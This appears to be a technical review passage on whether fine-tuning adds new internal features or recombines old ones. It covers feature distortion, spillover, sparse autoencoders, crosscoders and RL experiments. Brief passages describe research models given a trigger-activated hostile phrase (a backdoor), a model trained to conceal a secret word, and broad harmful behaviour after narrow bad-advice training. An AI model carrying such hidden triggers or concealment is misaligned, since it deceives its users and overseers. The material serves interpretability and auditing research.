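A network with one feature shows that fine-tuning with very small steps can still change the feature and cause errors on other inputs. Suppose the right answer is x1 + x2, and the pretrained feature is exactly x1 + x2. The network multiplies this feature by a readout weight v, which starts at 0. The only training example is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, with the answer 1. Training the readout alone gives v = 1, which is right for every input. If the feature also trains, it becomes b1·x1 + b2·x2, with both weights starting at 1. Because x2 = 0 in the example,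 b2 stays at 1. With very small steps, b1² − v² stays at 1, and training stops when v·b1 = 1, which gives b1 ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The network then gets the training example exactly right, but for x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 it gives 0.79 instead of 1.

Smaller steps would not help, because this calculation already assumes infinitely small ones. The error comes from the starting point. If v started at 1, the feature would not change, so Kumar and colleagues recommend training the readout first and then the whole network.

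Experiments on pretrained image models tested this. The models were trained on six datasets, then tested on similar images and on ten sets of images that differed from the training data, such as photographs and paintings after training on sketches. These are the average accuracies.

| Training method | Similar images | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Readout only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
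| Readout first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning improved results on familiar images but made them worse on unfamiliar ones. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. Even when the researchers used the unfamiliar test images to choose the best learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy on those images, compared with 67.1% for training the readout alone.

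Direct measurements of the features only partly support the explanation. In one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. This difference is in the predicted direction but small. In the theory, features outside the training directions don't move at all. Training the readout first had a much clearer effect, reducing the movement to 0.0011 for familiar images and 0.0009 for unfamiliar ones.

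The recommendation also depends on the old features being good. When they came from an older, weaker pretraining method, full fine-tuning could do better than training the readout alone, even on unfamiliar images. In Boursier and Flammarion's experiments, where the task needed a missing feature, training the readout first gave it the wrong weights and later damaged the old features.

Keeping the pretrained readout, as prompt-based fine-tuning does, avoids this problem. But a random readout can't be the whole reason that prompts make training lazier. Malladi and colleagues also added a new readout and trained it first, as Kumar and colleagues advise. The kernel still trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where it trailed by only about 3 points with a prompt.

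### Small movements with wide effects

Even when training is lazy and the features stay fixed, a small change in the weights can affect a model's answers to unrelated inputs. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues call this fine-tuning spillover in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. They define it as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on inputs that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect.

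Their theorem gives a lower limit on spillover for lazy training with a squared error. In simplified form,

spillover ≥ c·(γ·r/σ)²,

where r is the size of the model's initial error on the fine-tuning examples, σ is how strongly its outputs on those examples can respond to the weights, and c is a constant. The last quantity, γ, is the tangent-space overlap. It measures how much the outputs on other inputs must change, at least, when the weights move in directions given by the gradients of the fine-tuning examples.

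A model with two weights computes f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2. To raise its output by 1 on the input (1, 0), gradient descent adds 1 to w1, which also raises the output on (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6. If every input were ten times as large, adding only 0.1 to w1 would be enough, but the second output would still rise by 0.6.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models and on small networks with one attention layer. In the attention networks, a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights greatly reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large. In another test, spillover grew as the other inputs moved further from the fine-tuning examples. This is partly to be expected, because the researchers increased the distance by spreading the inputs more widely, and any change in the weights has a larger effect when the inputs are larger.

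This does not contradict Luo and colleagues' finding that a pull towards the pretrained weights preserved deleted rules. They measured whether the features survived, and the model's outputs changed just as fast with the pull as without it. Staying close to the base weights can therefore preserve a model's features even as its behaviour changes.

Spillover might help explain why narrow fine-tuning sometimes gives a language model a broad new trait. Awasthi and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered unrelated questions as if it lived in the 19th century. If the base model already has a feature for 19th-century writing, strengthening it may be the easiest way to fit the examples. This would be consistent with diagonal networks, where the penalty on unlearned features favours a strong old feature over a new, narrower one. Reusing the old feature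 would then make fine-tuning less precise, because that feature may affect far more than the task requires. Awasthi and colleagues did not test this explanation on a language model, and their lower limit weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows.

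## Whether the features found after fine-tuning are new

Evidence that a model has kept its old features doesn't show whether it has gained new ones, and probes only test for properties that researchers chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders instead extract candidate features from the activations alone, so researchers can compare the features found before and after fine-tuning. The results range from almost no new features to almost no surviving old ones, and much of that variation comes from the tools.

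### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer's activation vector usually holds a few thousand numbers, but models seem to represent many more features than that by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate these directions. In one common version, it turns an activation x into a long list of strengths z, then rebuilds x from the list:

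z = TopK(W_enc·(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b

TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The terms b and c are constant offsets. Each column of W_dec is a direction that serves as one entry in the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the k active entries, weighted by their strengths, and training minimises the error ‖x − x̂‖². Because few entries can be active at once, each tends to specialise in a recognisable property, such as Python code.

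Researchers can train a dictionary on the base model, freeze it and apply it to the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning only recombines features, the dictionary should reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations about as well as it did the base model's, although different entries may be active on a given token. If fine-tuning adds a feature with a new direction, the reconstruction error should rise whenever that feature is active.

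However, a small error doesn't rule out new features. Suppose two dictionary entries are at right angles and a new feature points exactly halfway between them. Either entry alone captures half of the new vector's squared length, but if both may be active, they reproduce it with zero error, even though the feature is new. Real dictionaries have many more entries than the activations have dimensions, so some combination of old entries can nearly always approximate a new direction, and only the limit on active entries makes this harder.

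### Feature drift in chat models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied this method to six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each base model, they trained a dictionary of 65,536 entries, with 100 active at a time, on the model's activations for pretraining text. They then tested each dictionary on the chat version of the same model, which its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions and hold conversations.

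The share of variance that the dictionaries failed to explain rose by 7 to 8%, and the dictionaries did about 9% worse than ones trained directly on the chat models. Most of the increase came from the change in text. The unexplained share rose by about 5% when the researchers gave the base models conversations instead of pretraining text, and by only another 2 to 3% when they switched to the chat models. The Qwen models showed very little increase, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

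Even 2 or 3% leaves room for many new features, because most features are rarely active. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand and accounts for a tenth of the activation's variance on those tokens, missing it entirely would add only 0.01% to the average error. Missing 250 such features would therefore add only 2.5%.

Galichin and colleagues also compared which entries were active when the base and chat models read the same tokens. They looked only at the roughly 13 to 17% of tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On each of these tokens, the entries active in both models made up 10 to 50% of those active in at least one, which means the models shared about 18 to 67 of their 100 active entries. They conclude that fine-tuning changes when old features are active, which they call feature drift, and does not need to add new ones.

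The overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a tiny change in an activation can switch which entries are active. Suppose two entries are 20 degrees apart and only one can be active at a time. If fine-tuning rotates an activation that lies between them from 9 to 11 degrees away from the first entry, the second becomes active instead and the overlap falls from 1 to 0, even though the old and new activations have a cosine similarity of 0.999. The researchers did not report how much overlap would remain after a random change of the same size.

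They used refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests, as a case study. Earlier research had found that a single direction largely controls refusal, and they tried to build this direction in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from entries of the base dictionary. The 64 entries that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the chat model gave a combined direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the true refusal direction. The 64 that responded most strongly in the base model gave 0.34, and just five entries were in both sets. Interventions confirmed that the entries chosen from the chat model's activations help cause refusal.

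A cosine of 0.51 accounts for about 26% of the direction's squared length. The other 74% could come from old features outside the 64, from errors in the dictionary or from something that fine-tuning built. By a rough calculation, the 64 best matches among 65,536 random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional activation space would also combine to a cosine of about 0.5. The researchers picked entries by their response to harmful requests rather than by their fit, so chance alone probably would not have reached 0.51. But both the target and the selection came from the chat model's activations, which makes a good fit more likely and also biases the comparison with 0.34. Drift evidently contributes to refusal, but it may not be the whole explanation.

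### An old direction with a new effect

Ward and colleagues found a direction in Llama's base model that made the reasoning model backtrack but not the base model. A feature like this can look unchanged in a dictionary even though its effect on the model has changed. They repeated the test at each of the 32 layers, and directions from both models worked best around layer 10. Directions from later layers raised the scores of words like "wait" more directly but caused less backtracking.

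Whether researchers find new features in a fine-tuned model can depend on which layer they choose, because an SAE describes one layer's activations but not what the layers above do with them. A comparison at layer 10 might find nothing new in the reasoning model, even though a higher layer now responds differently. An SAE trained on a layer above that change might find a new feature.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) studies models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and treats their activations during a chain of reasoning as switching among a small number of hidden states. The reasoning models had more distinct patterns of switching than their base models, and transplanting their dynamics into base models improved results on hard problems. The paper concludes that fine-tuning reorganises reasoning globally, which would be a much larger change than repurposing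 one direction. But a model could produce this change by activating old features in a new order, without forming new ones.

### Similar activations, different entries

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, also applied a frozen dictionary to fine-tuned models and found that the active entries changed much more than the activations did. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned model with 26 layers, on four tasks, using 50 examples for tool calling and 2,000 for each of the others. Google had published dictionaries for the original model, the largest with 262,144 entries. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models, first for their activations and then for the lists of strengths that the largest dictionary assigned to those activations.

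| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Entry strengths, layer 7 | Entry strengths, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The gap between the two measures doesn't require new features. A frozen dictionary has no entry for a new feature, so it can only represent the change as a different mixture of old ones. These dictionaries also set an entry's strength to zero below a threshold, so small changes in an activation can turn entries on or off. Chopra treats the gap as evidence of hidden semantic change, but did not test how much the strengths would change if the activations were altered by random noise of the same size as the change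 from fine-tuning.

Chopra also reports that refusal training was the only task to affect more entries in early layers than in late ones, with 30 entries switching on or off at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These counts are a poor measure of the amount of change, because the method lists the ten most affected entries for each unusual direction of change, and it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By the similarities in the table, refusal training changed the entries most at layer 22, as the other tasks did, and changed layer 7 about as much as maths training did. The evidence that safety training has an unusual effect on early layers is therefore weak.

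At layer 7, one direction accounted for 68 to 89% of the variance in the change from fine-tuning, depending on the task. At layer 22, the largest share for any direction was 17 to 33%. Training that added many separate features at layer 7 would probably have spread the change over more directions. But a few tokens with very large activations could also produce this result, so the concentration at layer 7 is only weak evidence that fine-tuning recombines existing features in early layers.

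### Features that seem to disappear

In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) trained a separate dictionary for each model instead of freezing one. They trained a one-layer transformer on English text and Python code, then fine-tuned copies on simple English stories or on Lua, another programming language. Each dictionary had 16,384 entries. They counted an entry as persisting if its activity over 3 million tokens had a correlation above 0.8 with that of some entry in the fine-tuned model's dictionary.

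Only 959 of the base model's features, about 6%, persisted in either fine-tuned model. Among those that persisted through fine-tuning on Lua and a later merger of the two models, a fifth tracked punctuation. A feature for assigning values to variables also persisted, with an average correlation of 85% across all the models. A feature for handling Python errors was lost in the Lua model, where its closest counterpart had a correlation of only 41% with it, which makes sense because the fine-tuning data contained only Lua.

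The 6% may greatly understate how many features survived, because two dictionaries can divide the same information differently. Suppose the base model's dictionary has one entry for all punctuation, while the fine-tuned model's dictionary has separate entries for commas, full stops and other marks, each covering a third of cases. The correlation between the general entry and any of the three is only about 0.58, so the method would count one feature as disappearing and three as emerging, even if the two models' activations were identical.

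Such differences can arise by chance, because training an SAE involves randomness. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, mention that this randomness makes it harder to match entries between separate SAEs. Horn and Elliott also trained each dictionary on a different mixture of text. They say their features match less well than those of two similar transformers trained on identical data, but they don't report how many entries would match between two dictionaries trained on the same model. Without that number, we can't tell how much of the 94% loss came from fine-tuning.

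### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder avoids having to match separate dictionaries by training one dictionary on both models at once. Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, introduced it in 2024. Write h for the base model's activation on some text and h′ for the fine-tuned model's activation on the same text. The crosscoder computes a single strength for each entry j from both activations,

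f_j = ReLU(e_j·h + e′_j·h′ + c_j),

where e_j and e′_j are learned vectors and c_j is an offset. It then reconstructs each activation with a separate set of directions, d_j for the base model and d′_j for the fine-tuned one (again leaving out constant offsets):

ĥ = Σ_j f_j·d_j and ĥ′ = Σ_j f_j·d′_j.

In the original version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + μ·Σ_j f_j·(‖d_j‖ + ‖d′_j‖).

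The last term, the L1 penalty, keeps most strengths at zero and penalizes long directions, so if an entry is useful for only one model, training should shrink its direction in the other towards zero. Researchers then classify an entry as shared if its directions in the two models have similar lengths, and as exclusive to the fine-tuned model if its direction in the base model has a length near zero.

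Recombination can produce entries exclusive to the fine-tuned model, so an exclusive entry is not enough to show that fine-tuning rebuilt a feature. Each crosscoder entry has only one strength on a given input, which applies to both models. Suppose fine-tuning makes an old feature active in a new context. The base model's activation doesn't contain the feature there, so a shared entry would fit the fine-tuned model but not the base model. The crosscoder can fit both by using an exclusive entry with the same direction in the new context.

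### The first exclusive features

Lindsey and colleagues called their first comparisons of models very preliminary and said the method produced many features they did not understand. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues investigated one reason for this by comparing small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. The features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to apparently unrelated things.

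The researchers traced the unusually frequent activation of exclusive entries to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared entry incurs the penalty for two directions but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is about twice that of an exclusive entry. An exclusive entry therefore has to cover more cases to get a place. The researchers reproduced the effect using a dictionary of 1,024 entries and artificial activations made from 700 known features, 500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model. The difference disappeared in another test with 450 features and 4,096 entries.

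Reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 entries for shared features, with a lower penalty, made most of the exclusive entries interpretable. Many of those exclusive to the fine-tuned model related to using tools or acting as a chatbot. A second comparison used a model trained to repeat a hostile phrase when a particular tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive entries related to that behaviour.

But the base and fine-tuned models had almost the same number of exclusive entries. If fine-tuning mostly added features, the fine-tuned model should have had more. In another artificial test, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave both models the same features but varied how often each feature was active in both at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once appeared as exclusive entries, in equal numbers for each model. So the exclusive features in the real models may have been old ones that fine-tuning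 had made active in different contexts. The researchers consider this plausible but not settled.

### What the L1 penalty got wrong

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two more ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

The penalty can erase a feature that is merely weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature has length 1 in the chat model's activation and 0.15 in the base model's, and an entry represents it with a strength of 1. If μ is 0.4, the best length a for the base direction minimises

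(0.15 − a)² + 0.4·a,

and with lengths unable to go below zero, the answer is 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model contains it too. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The penalty is also the same whether the crosscoder uses one shared entry or two exclusive ones. Suppose both models represent a feature with a direction of length 1. A shared entry with strength f has a penalty of f·(1 + 1) = 2f. A base-only entry and a chat-only entry with the same strength each have a penalty of f, for a total of 2f, and together they reconstruct both activations as well as the shared entry does. An old feature can therefore appear in the crosscoder as one feature lost and another gained, which the researchers call latent decoupling.

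Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder keeps only the strengths f_j with the n·k largest values of f_j·(‖d_j‖ + ‖d′_j‖) and sets the rest to zero. This doesn't directly penalize the length of a direction, and splitting a feature now uses up two of the n·k strengths instead of one.

The comparison of the two versions used Gemma 2 2B, at layer 13 of 26, with 73,728 entries, about 100 of them active at a time. An entry counted as exclusive to one model if its direction in the other model was at most a fifth as long.

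| Type of entry | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base model only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared, with similar lengths | 53,569 | 62,373 |

The researchers checked the base model directly and found that it also contained most of the features identified as chat-only with the L1 penalty. They saw the same problem in two Llama models and in a crosscoder that another group had trained, so the early reports probably overstated how many features fine-tuning adds.

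The figure of 134 is not a reliable count of new features either. BatchTopK favours shared entries. In the researchers' example, an entry that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone, so a real but modest new feature may be left out. Also, only 61% of the shared entries had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their directions in the two models, compared with 90% under the L1 penalty. Some entries counted as shared may therefore represent features that fine-tuning changed considerably.

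### The chat features that survived

The 134 remaining entries were mostly easy to interpret. One is active when a user states something false, and another when a user asks about the model's feelings or experiences. Others respond to jokes, missing information, a requested length or different reasons for refusing. About 40% are active mainly on the tokens that mark where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Little in the base model's training favored developing features for these markers, so some of the entries could be old features that fine-tuning made active in a new place in the text.

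Minder and colleagues found old directions in new contexts when they used the L1 penalty. In 109 cases, a chat-only entry and a base-only entry pointed in nearly the same direction, and 60% of these pairs were active mainly on different text. They found no such duplicates for the chat-only entries in the BatchTopK version. This makes those entries better candidates for new features, although a direction that matches no single old entry can still be a combination of several. In the BatchTopK version, the chat model also had far more exclusive entries than the base model, as one would expect if fine-tuning adds features and removes few. But the chat model's activations are larger overall, which shifts entries towards the chat side and may explain part of the difference.

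To measure how much these entries matter, the researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK entries most specific to the chat model and split them in half by how specific they were. They added each half to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's upper layers and compared the predictions with those of the complete chat model. The more chat-specific half removed 50% of the difference in predictions near the start of a response, while the other half removed only 6%. The most chat-specific entries therefore affect the model's behaviour.

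Even with every entry in its dictionary, the crosscoder removed only 59% of the difference over whole responses. Replacing just the part of the activations that it could not reconstruct removed slightly more. So the dictionary misses at least as much of what distinguishes the chat model as it captures, and what it misses might include new features that neither crosscoder found. The researchers also say that their method cannot tell a new feature from an old one that has become active in different places.

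### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

Chat training uses varied data and changes a model's behaviour on almost every input. Narrow fine-tuning, such as teaching a single false fact, is harder to study because the changes are small and rare. An ordinary crosscoder can reconstruct both models' activations well while capturing little of these changes.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed this by training a crosscoder to predict the difference between the models as well as the activations themselves. They reserved 20% of the entries for shared features and added a term to the loss that uses only the other 80%:

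‖(h′ − h) − Σ_j f_j·(d′_j − d_j)‖².

Shared entries therefore can't account for the difference. The researchers also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then ran both models on all the answers. The effects of fine-tuning were more likely to appear on this text, even if the prompts were unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models that fine-tuning had changed in known ways. Some had been trained on false facts, such as that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. One had been trained to conceal a secret word, another had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences, and others gave harmful responses in many areas after training on bad advice in one. Delta-Crosscoder found dictionary entries that affected the trained behaviour in all ten models, while the earlier crosscoders did so in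 at most six.

Adding one of these directions to the original model often produced the trained behaviour. For example, the original model normally rejected the false claim about baking but endorsed it when the researchers added the corresponding direction. Kassem and colleagues interpret a similar result for harmful advice as evidence that the capability was already present but normally inactive. This is the reverse of the backtracking case, where the base model already had the direction but did not backtrack in response to it.

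The experiment shows that the original model's upper layers can respond to the direction, but not that its lower layers ever produced it by themselves. Adding the direction strongly enough may also supply much of the new content, as a prompt containing the false fact would. The cat experiment suggests that the original feature was broader than the trained one. Adding the direction to the original model made it talk about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, rather than cats specifically. Fine-tuning may have narrowed an old animal feature or linked it to a new trigger.

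The "original" models in these experiments had already been instruction-tuned, as in Chopra's study. Narrow fine-tuning of such a model can reuse features from either pretraining or instruction tuning, so even a clear case of reuse would not show that the feature came from pretraining.

Because Delta-Crosscoder is designed to emphasize differences between models, Kassem and colleagues tested whether it would report differences that don't exist. They applied it to two identical copies of a Llama model, and every entry had almost the same length in both. The result is reassuring, but the test is fairly easy to pass because identical models produce identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare a model with a version whose weights had been changed without teaching it a new task.

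### Separating a new feature from an old one

These comparisons are also limited as evidence about lower-level features, because they all started well above the input. Chopra's earliest layer was about 27% of the way up the network, and Galichin and colleagues' was about 35%. Minder's and Kassem's groups both used a middle layer, and Horn and Elliott's transformer had only one layer. The comparisons could therefore have missed new early features, and a feature that looks new in the middle of the network may come from a change in the early layers or in the layers between them and the middle.

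The length of a crosscoder's directions may also be an unreliable sign of where a feature comes from. *fmxcoders* examines crosscoders that compare the layers of a single model, and finds that their entries had directions of similar length in many layers, but only one or two layers on average determined whether an entry was active. If the same happens in crosscoders that compare two models, a shared entry's activation could depend almost entirely on the fine-tuned model, and the entry could represent a new feature that only correlates with something in the base model.

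A fair comparison of features before and after fine-tuning therefore needs two baselines. One is to train a second dictionary on the unchanged base model and count the entries that fail to match by chance. The other is to train the base model on more of its own pretraining text and count the differences from the original that appear without a new task. The count after fine-tuning would be evidence of new features only if it were larger than both baselines.

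Baselines like these can estimate how many features are new but not identify which ones. To test the entry that is active when a user states something false, researchers could search a large body of text for places where the base model's activations already point strongly in the entry's direction. If those passages also contain false statements, and removing the direction changes the base model's predictions there, the feature is old and fine-tuning has only changed when it is active. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to track features across snapshots of a model during pretraining. Adding snapshots from fine-tuning could show whether a feature first appears at that stage.

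If the base model never used the direction, the next step would be to predict the entry's strength from the base model's activations at the same layer on the same text. The result would distinguish the three cases that x2, x1·x2 and x3 illustrated in the small network. If a linear probe succeeds, the fine-tuned model has probably given an old feature a new direction. If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, fine-tuning has built a new feature from information that this layer already had. If both fail, the layers below must now pass on something that they previously dropped or did not compute. The nonlinear probe would have to be small, because a large one could learn to compute the feature itself.

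## Whether fine-tuning can add missing skills and facts

Besides searching a model's activations for new features, researchers can look for questions that the fine-tuned model answers and the base model can't. Such results are only indirect evidence about features, because a new ability may come from old features, as 2·x1 − x2 did in the small network. Most studies of missing skills and facts don't look inside the model, but they can still test the simplest form of recombination, in which fine-tuning only makes a model do reliably what it already did occasionally.

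### Many attempts at the same problem

Language models usually choose each token at random according to the probabilities they have computed, so a model can fail a problem once and solve it on the next attempt. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability p per attempt, then on average

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

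If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, is 72%. If fine-tuning raises pass@1 but leaves pass@128 unchanged, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Nguyen and colleagues reported their olympiad results as pass@128 scores.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, and the models for mathematics had 7 to 32 billion parameters. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a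 set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to 0%. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@128 falls from almost 100% to 50%. In a single training run, Yue and colleagues saw pass@1 on the training problems rise from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

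A base model with hundreds of attempts might also guess some answers correctly. To check this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that the models solved, but in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 it produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. The results were similar in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check used only two competition problems.

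This is good evidence that these training runs mostly made existing solutions more likely. It fits the finding that training 13 parameters can be enough for a large gain in school maths. But it doesn't show that fine-tuning in general is limited to solutions the base model could already produce. In the same study, a model trained to imitate the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

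*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller model and is one of the few such studies to look at features. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 29 GSM8K problems that it had gotten wrong when it always chose the most likely token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts, but this was a fairly easy test because its average success rate on them was already 23.5% per attempt. The study also identified a small set of features whose removal substantially lowered the model's arithmetic accuracy. Adding those features to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training, so stronger activation of this set cannot explain most of the improvement.

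### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

If a base model can already solve most of the test problems, reinforcement learning is unlikely to teach it anything else. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore built a task that no model could have seen in pretraining. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or deleting repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16.

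Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given a function's definition and worked out its output for a given string. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so it had to memorise what each function does. In the second stage, the prompts named the functions without defining them, in nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x)), and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for the right final string. These nested calls used only some of the functions, and the test problems used the others.

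A problem's level is the number of functions nested in it. Reinforcement learning on level 1 alone brought accuracy on level 1 to about 90% but left it below 25% on level 2 and near zero on higher levels. Training that included level 2 raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on level 3 and from 1% to 15% on level 4, although the model had never trained on problems at those levels.

Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on the same level 2 problems. Here, the model generates solutions, the researchers discard those with wrong answers, and the model learns to imitate the rest. Rejection fine-tuning reached only 15% on level 2 and never more than 2.6% on level 3, compared with 64% and 27% for reinforcement learning.

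With more attempts, the model from the first stage caught up with the model trained on compositions on levels 1 and 2, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But on the deeper problems of level 5, the advantage of the model trained on compositions grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024.

The model's errors on level 3 also changed. The first-stage model mostly ignored one of the functions or misread the nesting. After reinforcement learning on level 2, it never ignored the nesting, and 55% of its answers failed because it applied a single function wrongly. Practising composition also helped with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew only the basic skills of both tasks solved 17% of problems with three numbers, and 35% after it had also practised composing string functions. A model that had practised composition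 but had not learned Countdown's basic skills failed completely.

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce solutions that the model practically could not produce before. It is less certain that composition itself was new to the model. Llama-3.1 was pretrained on a great deal of program code, where nested function calls are common. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 solutions that each involved a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one. Reinforcement learning could therefore have restored composition rather than taught it. Testing the original Llama on nested functions with their definitions in the prompt would help to separate these explanations.

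The model also wrote out its reasoning. It could compute g(x), write down the result and then apply f to it, so no layer had to represent f(g(x)) as a feature. Learning to do this may only require changing how the model chooses what to write next.

### New shortcuts from old rules

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided the uncertainty about pretraining by training a transformer from random weights on a small artificial language. Its rules replace one symbol with several or several with one. For example, one rule contracts "ae" to "c" and another contracts "bc" to "a". In pretraining the model saw only single rules, applied one after another. It then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and earned a reward if the final symbol was right.

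On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes more than 256 tokens. The pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts by merging rules, for example contracting "bae" directly to "a". These merged steps became common only after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered the single rules by about iteration 12,500, so they would not have shown up in a shorter run.

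A merged step resembles x1·x2 more closely than anything in the string experiment does, because the model performs two operations without writing the intermediate result. It is a new computation that depends entirely on old rules. The token limit exaggerates the contrast with the pretrained model, which may have been able to solve the problem, but only with a solution too long to fit. The researchers found similar merged steps when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logical circuits.

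They also explain why imitation did worse. Reinforcement learning here used GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and that a certain step appears in a of the successes and b of the failures. The push towards that step is then proportional to

a/n − b/(G − n).

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures, the result is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, and the step becomes less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on the four successes, so it learns to imitate the invalid step in two of them. In the experiment, imitation produced many new steps, but most were invalid.

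In other controlled experiments, models developed no new methods. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. Forward reasoning suits puzzles that ask for the result, and backward reasoning suits those that ask for the starting number. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, models that knew only one method levelled off at about 50 to 60% and never invented the other. Models that knew both learned which to use and reached at least 95%.

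Differences in training could explain part of the disagreement. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, used LoRA and penalised the model for moving away from its starting predictions. Yuan and colleagues used no such penalty, and Abdulsalam and colleagues trained for many thousands of iterations. But the missing method was also harder to learn, since a model that only works forwards would have to find a whole new procedure, while merging two rules takes only one step beyond what it knows.

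### When mastery of every step is not enough

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes two measurements of the base model that should predict what reinforcement learning can do. The first is full-solution support, the chance that the model produces at least one complete correct solution in a feasible number of attempts. In practice this is pass@K for the largest affordable K. The second is the coverage of atomic skills, the single steps that a solution needs. For a problem x that needs steps 1 to m,

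coverage(x) = min(q₁, …, qₘ),

where qⱼ is the model's accuracy on step j when the prompt supplies the right input and says which operation to perform. The minimum reflects the fact that one unreliable step can ruin the whole solution.

The two measurements define three regimes:

- Amplification: the model can perform every step and sometimes solves the whole problem. Training then mainly raises pass@1.
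- Composition-limited: the model can perform every step but almost never puts them together. Training can raise pass@k even at large k, provided the model earns a reward occasionally.
- Acquisition-limited: the model lacks at least one step, and needs other training before reinforcement learning can help.

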